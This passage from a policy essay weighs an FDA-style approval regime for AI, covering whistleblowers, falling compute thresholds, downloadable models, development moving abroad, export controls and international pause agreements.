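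Employees may notice a problem before any inspector does. According to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two people at OpenAI warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Those employees could also have taken their warning to an ethics board or a regulator with the power to impose a hold, if there had been one.

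The FDA also depends on insiders to report deception. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former employee of the generic drug maker Ranbaxy, told the agency that the company had invented test data. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and paid $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Eight years would be a very long time in AI, but the case shows that even a regulator that inspects companies and requires them to submit evidence can miss deception without an insider's help.

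### Cheaper training and downloadable models

Detecting AI development by the computing power it uses gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year, the run that needed 29,000 chips would need about 3,200 two years later. A regulator could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to supervise many more companies, including some that pose little danger.

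Anyone with suitable computers can use or alter a published model without having to train their own, and a regulator has little chance of finding them. A law could forbid American companies to host an unapproved model, much as the FDA can turn back an unapproved drug at the border, but people can smuggle a file far more easily than a shipment of pills.

Such a ban would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai to respond to the attack on its systems, according to Fortune (2026). An American approval rule could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the model, though it might have stopped Hugging Face from using it. Once a model is public, a government can probably do more by helping people fix their software than by trying to control every copy.

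### Would development move abroad?

A common objection to a national approval rule is that it would move dangerous work to another country. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that looser rules abroad could attract laboratories and data centres, and that a foreign government might sponsor its own. They think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs, because the harm can spread so easily across borders. A country with weak drug laws mainly endangers its own patients, whereas an AI agent can attack computers anywhere.

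They reply that European drug rules moved towards the stricter American ones. European countries long accepted cheaper trials that measured fewer effects, summaries in place of full data, and an easier standard for approval, but many observers now think the European system is stricter than the American one.

Access to customers was probably part of the reason. A company that wants to sell a drug to Americans has to satisfy the FDA wherever it does its research, so it has a reason to run trials that meet the higher standard. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States also set up a joint body to align the regulators' requirements. An American AI law could similarly influence foreign developers that want American customers.

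An FDA for AI would have less influence over experiments than over sales. Many drug companies now run their first human trials in Australia, where an ethics committee's approval is usually enough to begin, and later apply to sell the drug in the United States. Countries' standards for sale can therefore converge while early research moves to wherever it is easiest to start. This seriously weakens the comparison with drugs, because much of the danger from AI may come from early research. A developer that did not plan to sell its model in the United States would have even less reason to follow American rules.

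The United States could try to limit what foreign developers can build. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and would stop Chinese companies from renting data centres remotely. He would also crack down on distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. This argument depends on the lead lasting, and the measures offer little protection against an American company's model once somebody has stolen it.

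The alternative is an agreement to pause together. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American reports that the company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and wanted a credible way to show that everyone had slowed down. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side kept inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory for 13 years. Inspectors could watch a large data centre in the same way, but they would also need to know what its chips were doing, and companies and governments would be reluctant to show them.

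After Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, the United States, Japan and Canada followed with similar bodies. But opening an institute is much easier than giving it the power to stop a company, and drug standards took decades to converge across countries even though every government could see how drugs affected its own patients.
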